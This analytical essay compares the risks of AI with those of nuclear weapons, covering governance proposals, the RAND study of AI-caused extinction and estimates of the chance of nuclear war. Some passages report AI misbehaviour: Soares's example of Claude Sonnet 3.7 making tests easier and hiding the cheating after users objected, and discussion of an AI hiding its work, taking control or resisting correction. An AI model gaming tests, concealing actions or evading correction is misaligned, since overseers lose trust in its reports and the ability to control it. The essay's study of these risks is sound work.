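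Klyman and Piliero also stress that companies build most AI and that it spreads easily. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced only two. Moving reactors or centrifuges across a border attracts attention, but anyone can download a published model and cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. Klyman and Piliero would therefore focus more on limiting what states do with AI than on limiting who has it. Their examples include the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restrained dangerous manoeuvres without limiting the size of either navy, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each country answerable for what its companies do in space.

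Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn go further in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), arguing that AI is "not a weapon at all" and that most of its uses will be commercial. They expect even armed forces to use it mainly to support decisions and other work away from the weapons themselves. They also doubt that governments can restrict access to AI as they do to plutonium. Klyman and Piliero think AI's need for scarce chips is one real similarity with the bomb. But Horowitz and Kahn expect the few companies that dominate chip production to lose their lead in time, and they note that Nvidia chips have been smuggled into China.

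Horowitz and Kahn's most interesting point is that countries gain from the two technologies in different ways. Even one crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, because its value rises gradually with its quality, so there is no single moment when a country goes from not having it to having it. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception and give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. This is a large exception, because people who compare AI with nuclear war are mostly worried about superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn give good reasons not to regulate a bank's loan software as strictly as nuclear material, but those reasons have little bearing on a system that could outwit every government.

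### Slow harm and slow institutions

In *Today's AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack liken AI to nuclear winter rather than to nuclear explosions, meaning damage that spreads unpredictably from one system to another. They think this damage has begun, with disinformation, political polarisation and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of what is real. They also warn that all-or-nothing thinking caused some of the most dangerous behaviour of the arms race.

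The comparison with nuclear winter is hardly reassuring, since nuclear winter might kill more people than the explosions. The comparison does suggest that people might have time to interrupt the damage. But they might not use that time, because no single step in a slow decline forces anyone to act, and Rendall's explanation of why people neglect nuclear war applies to gradual harms too. The examples are also much milder than famine, and they concern the AI of 2024 rather than anything more capable.

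In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics believe superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles.

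This is a change of emphasis from *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor argued against treating AI as a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet. The three now say they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote, which suggests that AI can't yet do open-ended research.

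Kapoor and colleagues make a moderate case for calm, arguing that courts, professions and regulators keep society stable while the technology changes, though these institutions need serious reform to go on doing so. They expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they don't rely on non-proliferation or on making the models themselves safe. They want many kinds of defence, and consider resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected.

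However, bottlenecks mainly slow people who respect them. A drug company has to wait for a regulator's approval, but someone who wants to spread a disease does not. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect that AI will take time to change medicine or the economy than to expect that a deliberate attack would fail. Resilience is the right answer to that objection, but governments did little to prepare for the failure of nuclear deterrence, which is a discouraging precedent.

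### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) explains that he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could, through nuclear war, disease or climate change.

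They concluded that nuclear weapons would not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too scattered. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

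Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal. Even then, causing extinction would require finding the people who lived too remotely to be infected. If one person in 10,000 lived that remotely, another 800,000 would survive however deadly the diseases were.

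Vermeer therefore thinks it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical means, get people's help or hide its work from them, and keep itself running after society collapsed. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he does not want to shut down AI research but does want stronger safety measures and planning.

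Vermeer writes that nuclear war feels like a more real concern to him than AI doom. That may be right about catastrophes in general, but his findings imply that AI poses the greater risk of extinction, since he thinks engineered diseases might kill everyone and an all-out nuclear war would not. This is a problem for the argument for calm, because if nuclear war could never have killed everyone, the world has not spent eighty years living with a risk of extinction and has no such experience to draw on.

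The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such dangers, thinks RAND should have studied AI takeover rather than extinction. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that an AI would first need only to take control, and conquerors rarely have to kill everyone to do that. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. Once in power, an AI could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it liked. The group also sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined.

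The distinction between losing control and dying out is sound, but Rotterdam illustrates it poorly. A German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and Germany threatened to bomb other cities next. The bombing persuaded the Dutch commander-in-chief to surrender because that force was behind it, and an AI would need some equivalent. One reader also complained that the reply never gives an example of a method that RAND missed. Losing control would make extinction easier, but whether extinction followed would depend on what the AI was trying to achieve.

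### No Hiroshima for AI

Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, whereas governments built the nuclear rules in response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Hatz found the same contrast in several works she reviewed. After 1945 nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb did, but there is no comparable agreement about AI.

Nuclear extinction has never been demonstrated either. Hiroshima showed that one bomb could destroy a city, but not that a war could end civilisation, and the evidence for nuclear winter still comes from models that researchers dispute. Those models do at least start from fires and explosions that scientists have measured, while the fear of losing control of AI depends on extrapolating from minor incidents to systems far more capable than any in use. This makes the AI risk harder to estimate, but it does not show that the risk is small.

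A visible disaster did not lead quickly to control of nuclear weapons either. Ten months after Hiroshima, the American and Soviet governments were already deadlocked over the Baruch Plan. A government that waits for a similar disaster before acting on AI might get proof of the danger and still fail to reach an agreement.

### Weapons that wait for orders

Some critics think the comparison is too mild, mainly because an AI system may pursue aims that nobody gave it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains this reasoning in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast.

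He starts with how companies make AIs, which he describes as "grown rather than crafted". Programmers write a training process that adjusts an enormous network until it performs well, instead of writing the AI's behaviour line by line, and they understand little of what forms inside the network.

Good behaviour during training therefore reveals little about what the system is pursuing. Soares compares this to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sugar and fat that kept them well fed. Anyone watching them would have thought they wanted a healthy diet. The difference became obvious when their descendants invented junk food. An AI could likewise pursue a goal that happened to match its designers' wishes until it became capable enough to have other options. If a superintelligence then used the world's resources for its own purposes, people would die as a side effect.

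Soares's evidence includes Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests easier instead of writing a program that passed them. When users objected, it apologised, then did the same thing again and hid it better. Soares infers that it knew what the users wanted and did something else.

The example supports his claim that training can produce behaviour nobody asked for, but it is much weaker evidence that a future system would kill everyone. As he acknowledges, ordinary good behaviour can't settle that question, because both his theory and a more hopeful one predict that today's systems will usually be helpful. He compares testing an AI to letting a would-be dictator run a village for a week, which would not show what the person would do with an army. The comparison is a fair warning about the limits of testing, but it also means that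 a long record of good behaviour would do little to change his mind.

Other writers think the idea of a superintelligence with its own interests is a mistake. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the idea to the science fiction of the 1990s and call it a scandal that this "dream" still shapes debate. But an idea isn't false because it came from fiction. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, decades before they were built. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives three direct reasons to think superintelligence is possible: company executives say they plan to build it, AI could speed up AI research, and no law of physics confines intelligence to living brains. These are reasons to expect very capable systems, but they don't settle whether such systems would have aims that conflict with human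 ones.

Bombs have not always done what their makers expected either. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The extra 9 megatons equalled about 600 Hiroshima bombs, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. But the explosion was over in moments, and the designers could correct their calculations before the next test. If an AI system escaped control, the mistake would continue, and the system might resist correction.

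### What deterrence takes for granted

Nuclear deterrence requires leaders who can hold back their own weapons and who fear retaliation. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that fear in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons against its enemies, because its leaders know nobody would win. They call AI development "a race to suicide" and think that governments that understood this would join a ban on superintelligence and help enforce it.

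The difficulty is that leaders would have to believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Suppose a leader values that success at B and counts everyone's death as a loss of L. If x is the chance that everyone dies, going ahead looks worthwhile when

(1 − x) × B > x × L

If the loss from disaster is ten times as large as the gain from success, building the system is worth the risk to any leader who puts the chance of disaster below about 9%. A leader who puts it at 5% will therefore build, while one who puts it at 50% will not. A government that attacks a well-armed nuclear state can hardly believe it has a 95% chance of escaping retaliation. Fear for their own lives can therefore restrain nuclear rivals who agree on little else, but it restrains AI developers only if they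 roughly agree on the danger.

Deterring the AI itself would be harder still, because a threat of destruction works only on something that wants to survive and can't get out of reach. An AI might not care about surviving, or might have copies on computers that nobody could find. The sabotage scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues propose avoids this problem because it is meant to deter governments before a superintelligence exists, but it would not help once one had escaped.

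Yudkowsky and Soares still use the nuclear record when they discuss what governments can do. They think humanity has done "a pretty good job" of managing nuclear proliferation, and they cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban by force. This is consistent, because two technologies can pose different dangers while the politics of restraining them is similar. But the precedent is narrow. The United States attacked a much weaker country that had no nuclear weapons, which shows little about how anyone would enforce a ban against the United States or China.

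### Which differences affect whether the risk is tolerable

Several of the differences that critics mention make nuclear treaties hard to copy. Fewer of them make the risk from AI easier to accept.

| How AI differs from nuclear weapons | What it means for copying nuclear treaties | What it means for tolerating the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military uses overlap | Inspectors have no equivalent of bomb-grade uranium to look for | Little by itself |
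| Private companies build it | Governments have to control companies before they can keep promises to one another | Companies may take risks that no voter approved |
| Copying is easy | A single leak can defeat limits on who has it | More people could cause a disaster |
| It has many uses | A broad ban would cost more | Greater benefits might justify more risk |
| It has not yet caused mass deaths | Governments feel less pressure to agree | The size of the risk is less certain |
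| It might act on its own aims | Deterring governments would not restrain the system | People might be unable to end a disaster once it began |

The ease of copying AI models is usually cited as an argument against an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it may also be a reason for alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of a dangerous technology independently has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. With nine holders, the number of nuclear states today, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999^9, or about 0.9%. With a thousand holders it is 63%. To keep the risk at 0.9%, each of the thousand would have to be about 110 times less likely to cause a catastrophe. Horowitz and Kahn could reply that the models now in circulation can't do that much damage, and that defenders can use them too. If they are right, the reason for calm is that the models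 are weak or the defences good, not that the nuclear comparison fails.

The many uses of AI are a better reason to accept some risk. Nuclear weapons offer mainly security and status, while AI can also help treat diseases and raise incomes. But in the Clearer Thinking interview, Soares proposes letting companies keep running current AIs while governments stop the training of new ones, and he expects most consumers to notice very little. To justify the risk of building superintelligence, its supporters therefore have to show what it would add to the benefits of current AIs.

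Hatz defends imperfect comparisons in general. The 43 works she reviewed cover the early control of new technologies, international security, international institutions and safety rules within countries. They readily acknowledge the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and most agree, for instance, that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, warnings and precedents for bold proposals.

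The philosopher Toby Ord draws one warning from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and was infiltrated by Soviet spies despite its wartime secrecy. He concludes that an AI laboratory should not leave its safety work until just before it builds a powerful system, on the assumption that secrecy will keep rivals far behind. Stafford and colleagues combine an arms race and a patent race in a model where spending on safety can raise the total risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. Zaidi and Dafoe point to the 1946 plans for international control as evidence that ideas that normally seem extreme can get a serious hearing.

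None of this depends on AI being as dangerous as nuclear weapons, or dangerous in the same way. Hatz's selection of works favours her conclusion somewhat, since she included only those that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, and people who think the comparison worthless seldom write such works. She also quotes the more basic caution that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can tell which of its features were typical.

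Her defence covers lessons about how people behave. Whether the danger comes from warheads or software, spies will steal secrets, institutions will protect the technologies they depend on, and voters will care more about this year's prices than a distant danger. The argument for calm depends on a more specific claim, that AI is no more dangerous than the nuclear risk people have already tolerated. An analogy that is useful in other ways can't establish that claim, and it can't provide the estimate of AI's danger used in the gamble argument either.

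## How likely nuclear war has been, and what eighty years without one show

People who argue for calm and people who speak of a gamble disagree about how dangerous the past eighty years were. Nobody can measure that danger directly, so researchers estimate it by counting the years without a nuclear war, breaking the path to war into steps, or asking experts and forecasters.

### Counting the quiet years

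No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since August 1945, a record of 81 years. This record is evidence against a very high risk, though it doesn't prove that the risk was zero. If the annual chance of nuclear war is p, the chance of 81 years without one is (1 − p)^81, which falls below 5% once p is above about 3.6%. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, applied the same test to the 37 years after 1975 and could reject only annual risks above about 8%.

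Turning this upper limit into an estimate requires an assumption about which risks were plausible before looking at the record. Laplace's rule of succession treats every annual risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, and gives (0 + 1)/(81 + 2), or 1.2% a year. Giving equal weight instead to each tenfold step between 0.001% and 10% leads to about 0.2% from the same record, so the starting assumption alone changes the estimate sixfold.

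Counting also treats 1962 as no more dangerous than 1992, and it doesn't distinguish small nuclear wars from large ones. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) defines nuclear war as any nuclear attack by one state on another, whatever its size.

### Breaking the path to war into steps

Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by listing the steps that would lead to it and checking how often the first few have occurred. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000, but engineers could have seen the danger from its tyre failures. Its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash, a tyre burst, the tank ruptured, the fuel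 caught fire and the plane came down.

Hellman applies this reasoning to nuclear deterrence, which he dates from 1955. He thinks an annual risk of 10% is too high, because the chance of surviving the 66 years to 2021 would have been about one in a thousand. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean the world could probably go on as it is for about a thousand years. With one crisis like Cuba every 66 years, there would be about 15 such crises in that time, and he expects at least one would end in nuclear war. So he estimates the risk at about 1% a year, meaning anywhere from a third of a per cent to 3%. He uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably, although he accepts that a nuclear war could stay limited.

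His lower bound depends on how dangerous a crisis like the one in 1962 really is.

| Chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war | Annual risk, at one crisis every 66 years | Chance of at least one war in 15 crises |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015% | 14% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 79% |
| 33% | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 0.76% | over 99.9% |

Even if every crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis had a 50% chance of leading to nuclear war, the annual risk would be below 1%, so Hellman's central estimate must include some risk from other sources. Baum (2018) reports in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* that Hellman's 2008 model, which covered only such crises, gave an annual risk of 0.02% to 0.5%.

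Barrett and colleagues studied one of those other sources, a war that begins because the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. When one American sensor detects a possible launch, officers hold a first conference. If a second kind of sensor also detects it, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they are still convinced that an attack is underway, the president joins a missile attack conference and decides whether to fire before the enemy's missiles land. Each year from 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 first conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. As far as is publicly known, no American alarm has ever led to a missile attack conference.

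The researchers combined these frequencies with estimates for the later steps and ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random each time. The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%.

The weakest figure in the model is the chance that a leader who saw a convincing alarm would fire. The researchers knew of one leader who had faced that decision, Boris Yeltsin in 1995, and he did not fire. For a step that has never gone wrong, their method starts by treating every probability of failure as equally likely, which after a single case gives an average chance of one in three. If leaders would nearly always wait for confirmation, the risk is much lower than the model estimates. The alarm figures were also thirty years old, because the American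 warning command had stopped publishing them. But the model might instead underestimate the risk, because it leaves out many ways a warning system could fail.

Two earlier models in Baum's review reached opposite extremes. In 1985, Marsh calculated that two kinds of American sensor would falsely report land-based missiles at the same moment about once in 20,000 years. Bernard Bereanu assumed that a country would fire whenever it could not resolve an alarm in time, and that missiles would keep getting faster. On those assumptions, war was eventually certain. But missile speeds have barely changed, and officers have declined to act on alarms they could not yet disprove.

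### Asking experts and forecasters

The largest survey of nuclear experts is by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

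The table shows the results of these and earlier surveys as annual rates. The figures for 1,000 deaths come from 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* and the others from Williams and colleagues.

| Event | Who estimated it | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack anywhere, including by terrorists | 79 security experts, 2005 | 2.2% |
| Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 0.7% |
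| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | Experts, 2022 | 0.6% |
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | Experts, 2024 | 0.26% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | Experts, 2022 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.05% |

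Much of the apparent disagreement about the risk of nuclear war comes from these differences in definition. The rates fall from 2.2% to 0.05% as the event becomes more severe. But in 2024, superforecasters gave the same rate for 10 million deaths as a different group had given two years earlier for about 800 million, so the estimates are rough at best.

Some surveys measure how many experts expect a nuclear weapon to be used, not how likely each expert thinks it is. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 experts on world affairs and found that 22% expected a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years.

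Median estimates also obscure enormous disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and others studied imaginary crises set in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from each stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, the highest chance of all-out nuclear war implied by a participant's figures was about 1 in 11, and the lowest was about 10^20 times smaller. At the lowest estimate, if the crisis happened once a second, such a war would take over 2,000 times the age of the universe to occur, on average.

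Participants who gave the most extreme numbers probably just meant that the event was practically impossible. Small differences at each step also multiply. A person who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets one in 100,000, and a person who gives each 1% gets one in 10 billion. Estimates differed widely even without the extremes, and they were unrelated to participants' fields of expertise. Forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with what happened, but nuclear wars are too rare for this.

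### Whether an overall figure is useful

The National Academies reviewed these methods in 2023 and made no estimate of their own. They concluded that there is too little direct evidence to calculate the chance of nuclear war from past events, and that although near misses and false alarms provide some statistical information, expert judgement has to fill the gaps. They thought an overall figure "may have little or no policy relevance", because it would be so uncertain. They saw more use in narrower questions, such as how much a particular safeguard would help.

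The false-alarm model shows why, because Barrett and colleagues could compare the risk with and without a change in policy even though they could not say whether the annual risk was 0.02% or 7%. If both countries convincingly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. In Williams and colleagues' survey, the median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), which describes what appears to be the same survey, respondents thought a promise not to use nuclear weapons first would reduce the risk less.

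Still, nobody can decide whether deterrence was worth its risk without some overall estimate of that risk, and officials use such estimates whether or not they are reliable. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that in the autumn of 2022, American intelligence put the chance that Russia would use a tactical nuclear weapon at 50% if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Carnegie links this assessment to an American diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using one.

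### October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the most important piece of evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Hellman thinks the worst month of the crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the danger since 1955. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first, President Kennedy and most of his advisers favoured bombing the missile sites and then invading. After nearly a week of secret discussion, he chose a naval blockade instead.

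The advisers did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, later said that invading American troops would almost surely have been attacked with nuclear weapons. The US government learned of these weapons only in 1992.

Three incidents on 27 October could have started the fighting.

- A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any missile site that did this, but he decided not to.
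- Another U-2 got lost over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. The two groups of fighters never met.
- American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

The submarine incident is the most famous and the least certain. In one account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another account, which Baum and colleagues also cite, Arkhipov helped calm him, but the submarine was never close to firing. Hellman suggests that, if the first account is right, there was about a 25% chance that the torpedo would have been used.

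The people in charge disagreed just as much about the danger. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, reported that the president put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the risk of a nuclear exchange was one in a hundred, and Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon saw no real risk of one. Kennedy was speaking of war, which might have stayed conventional, so his figure and Bundy's are not strictly comparable. A 2013 study by Carl Lundgren nevertheless averaged Bundy's 1% with the middle of Kennedy's range to get a 21.3% chance of nuclear war over Cuba. Lundgren's total for the whole Cold War, 61% or about 2% a year, rests heavily on personal judgements like these.

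None of the Americans knew about the torpedo or the battlefield weapons at the time, which is a reason to think the lower estimates were too low. But Kennedy repeatedly avoided steps that would have led to fighting, and Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. A calculation that leaves out the effect of their choices will overstate the danger.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him on board. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

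On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command centres. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected no launches. The same thing happened three days later. The cause was a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that an aide once woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when he learned it was a false alarm. The time of the call fits the alarm of 3 June better than the one the previous November.

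The most dangerous false alarm may have been the Soviet one of 26 September 1983. Relations with the United States were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people aboard. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

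Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors and then the Soviet leader would still have had to decide how to respond. Barrett and colleagues therefore rank the incident below the false alarm of January 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine missile and the alarm reached Yeltsin. But relations were good in 1995, and in 1983 a Soviet leader who expected an attack might have been quicker to believe a report of one.

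### Safeguards or luck

The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that no such incident since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 support his view fairly well. The American system required more than one kind of evidence, and officers checked the sensors and found no missiles. On this reading, a false alarm that goes no further shows that the system works.

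Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz about the spread of nuclear weapons, was more pessimistic. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American military records, he found that safeguards could themselves create danger. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of bad wiring, an airfield in Wisconsin received the alarm as an order to take off, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear missiles. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. Sagan also thought military organisations learned too little from such events, because people had reasons to play down their own mistakes.

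Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist in Paris, says luck was responsible whenever people avoided a nuclear explosion without controlling events, or after their controls had failed. He argues that officials and scholars who credit every good outcome to good management become overconfident about the next crisis.

The incidents differed in how many further checks remained when they ended. In November 1979 there were several, including the president. On the Soviet submarine, if the first account is true, there may have been only one, and Arkhipov was aboard by chance. Safeguards ended most false alarms, but luck seems to have played a larger part in October 1962.

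The many near misses that did not lead to nuclear war suggest that the average one was not very dangerous, but they are compatible with a serious risk overall. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the war of 1945 itself. If each of the other 59 had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of escaping every time would have been 0.9^59, or about 0.2%, so the average risk was probably much lower than 10%. At 1% each, the chance of escaping them all would have been 55%, and the total risk would still have been about 0.7% a year, close to Hellman's estimate.

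### What 81 years can prove

Bayes' rule shows how much eighty years without nuclear war should change someone's estimate of the annual risk. It multiplies the initial belief in each possible level of risk by the chance of eighty years without nuclear war at that level, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, a person might begin with equal belief in annual risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

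| Annual risk of nuclear war | Initial belief | Chance of 81 years without war | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 92% | 67% |
| 1% | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| 5% | 33% | 1.6% | 1% |

Surviving 81 years without nuclear war is strong evidence against an annual risk of 5%, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%. A world with a 1% annual risk would get through 81 years almost half the time, so the record favours 0.1% by only about two to one. Favouring it by twenty to one would take about 331 years without nuclear war, until 2276.

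This gives the optimists real support, because the person's average estimate falls from 2% a year to about 0.44%. But it does not settle whether deterrence was worth the risk. In the earlier example, where deterrence prevented great-power wars, it saved lives on balance only if the annual risk of nuclear war was below 0.05%. The record favours 0.05% over 1% by about 2.2 to one, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by almost as much.

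The choice of starting date also changes the answer.

| Period counted | Belief in 0.1% | Belief in 1% | Belief in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since August 1945 | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| Since 1955, as Hellman counts | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| Since the Soviet Union ended in 1991 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Since the start of 1945, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 15% | 72% | 13% |

The last row adds one year with nuclear war to the 81 without, which makes 1% the best-supported estimate of the annual risk by a wide margin. There is good reason to leave that year out, because only one country had the bomb in 1945 and Japan could not be deterred by a weapon it did not know about. But starting the count just after the only nuclear attacks in history guarantees a record without nuclear war. The earliest years add little evidence anyway, because a nuclear war between two nuclear powers was impossible before 1949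 and the Soviet arsenal remained small for some time after that.

### If a war would leave nobody to count it

The calculation assumes that people would be around to notice if things had gone badly, but a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Every generation that looks back will therefore find that humanity has survived, whether extinction was very unlikely or very likely. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how this selection effect biases estimates of extinction risk and called it the "anthropic shadow".

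Some philosophers reply that survival is still evidence. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have lived to see any other result, but it would be absurd not to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, humanity was more likely to reach 2026 if the risk was low, so people can reasonably treat their survival as evidence that it was. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason in such cases.

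For nuclear war the dispute matters less than it may seem, because most researchers expect such a war to leave survivors. The effect can be estimated by accepting the objection in full. Imagine many possible histories since 1945, and treat yourself as a person picked at random from everyone alive at the end of them. If a war leaves a share s of humanity alive, and Q is the chance of 81 years without war, the chance that such a person sees a clean record is

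Q / (Q + (1 − Q) × s)

Using this in place of Q in the earlier example gives the following beliefs.

| Share of humanity that survives a nuclear war | Belief in 0.1% | Belief in 1% | Belief in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| Half | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| A tenth | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Nobody | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If half of humanity would survive a nuclear war, the selection effect hardly changes the result. It removes the evidence completely only if every nuclear war would kill everyone. People who believe that, as many respondents in the Russian polls did, have the least reason to be reassured by eighty years without one. How likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone is a separate question.

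### C. P. Snow's ten years

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The decade passed without a nuclear attack. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and John Mueller, who doubts that nuclear weapons kept the peace, have both cited the prediction as one of many failed prophecies of nuclear doom. They argue that intelligent people have predicted this catastrophe since 1945 and have always been wrong, so later warnings deserve less belief.

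Snow was predicting what would happen if governments failed to agree to stop nuclear tests, the arms race sped up and more countries built the bomb. Governments did agree to a partial test ban in 1963, but this only partly excuses his prediction, because the arms race continued and China and France built arsenals. He had accidents in mind as well as war. Less than a month after he spoke, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two nuclear bombs. According to 80,000 Hours, five of the six safety mechanisms on one of them failed.

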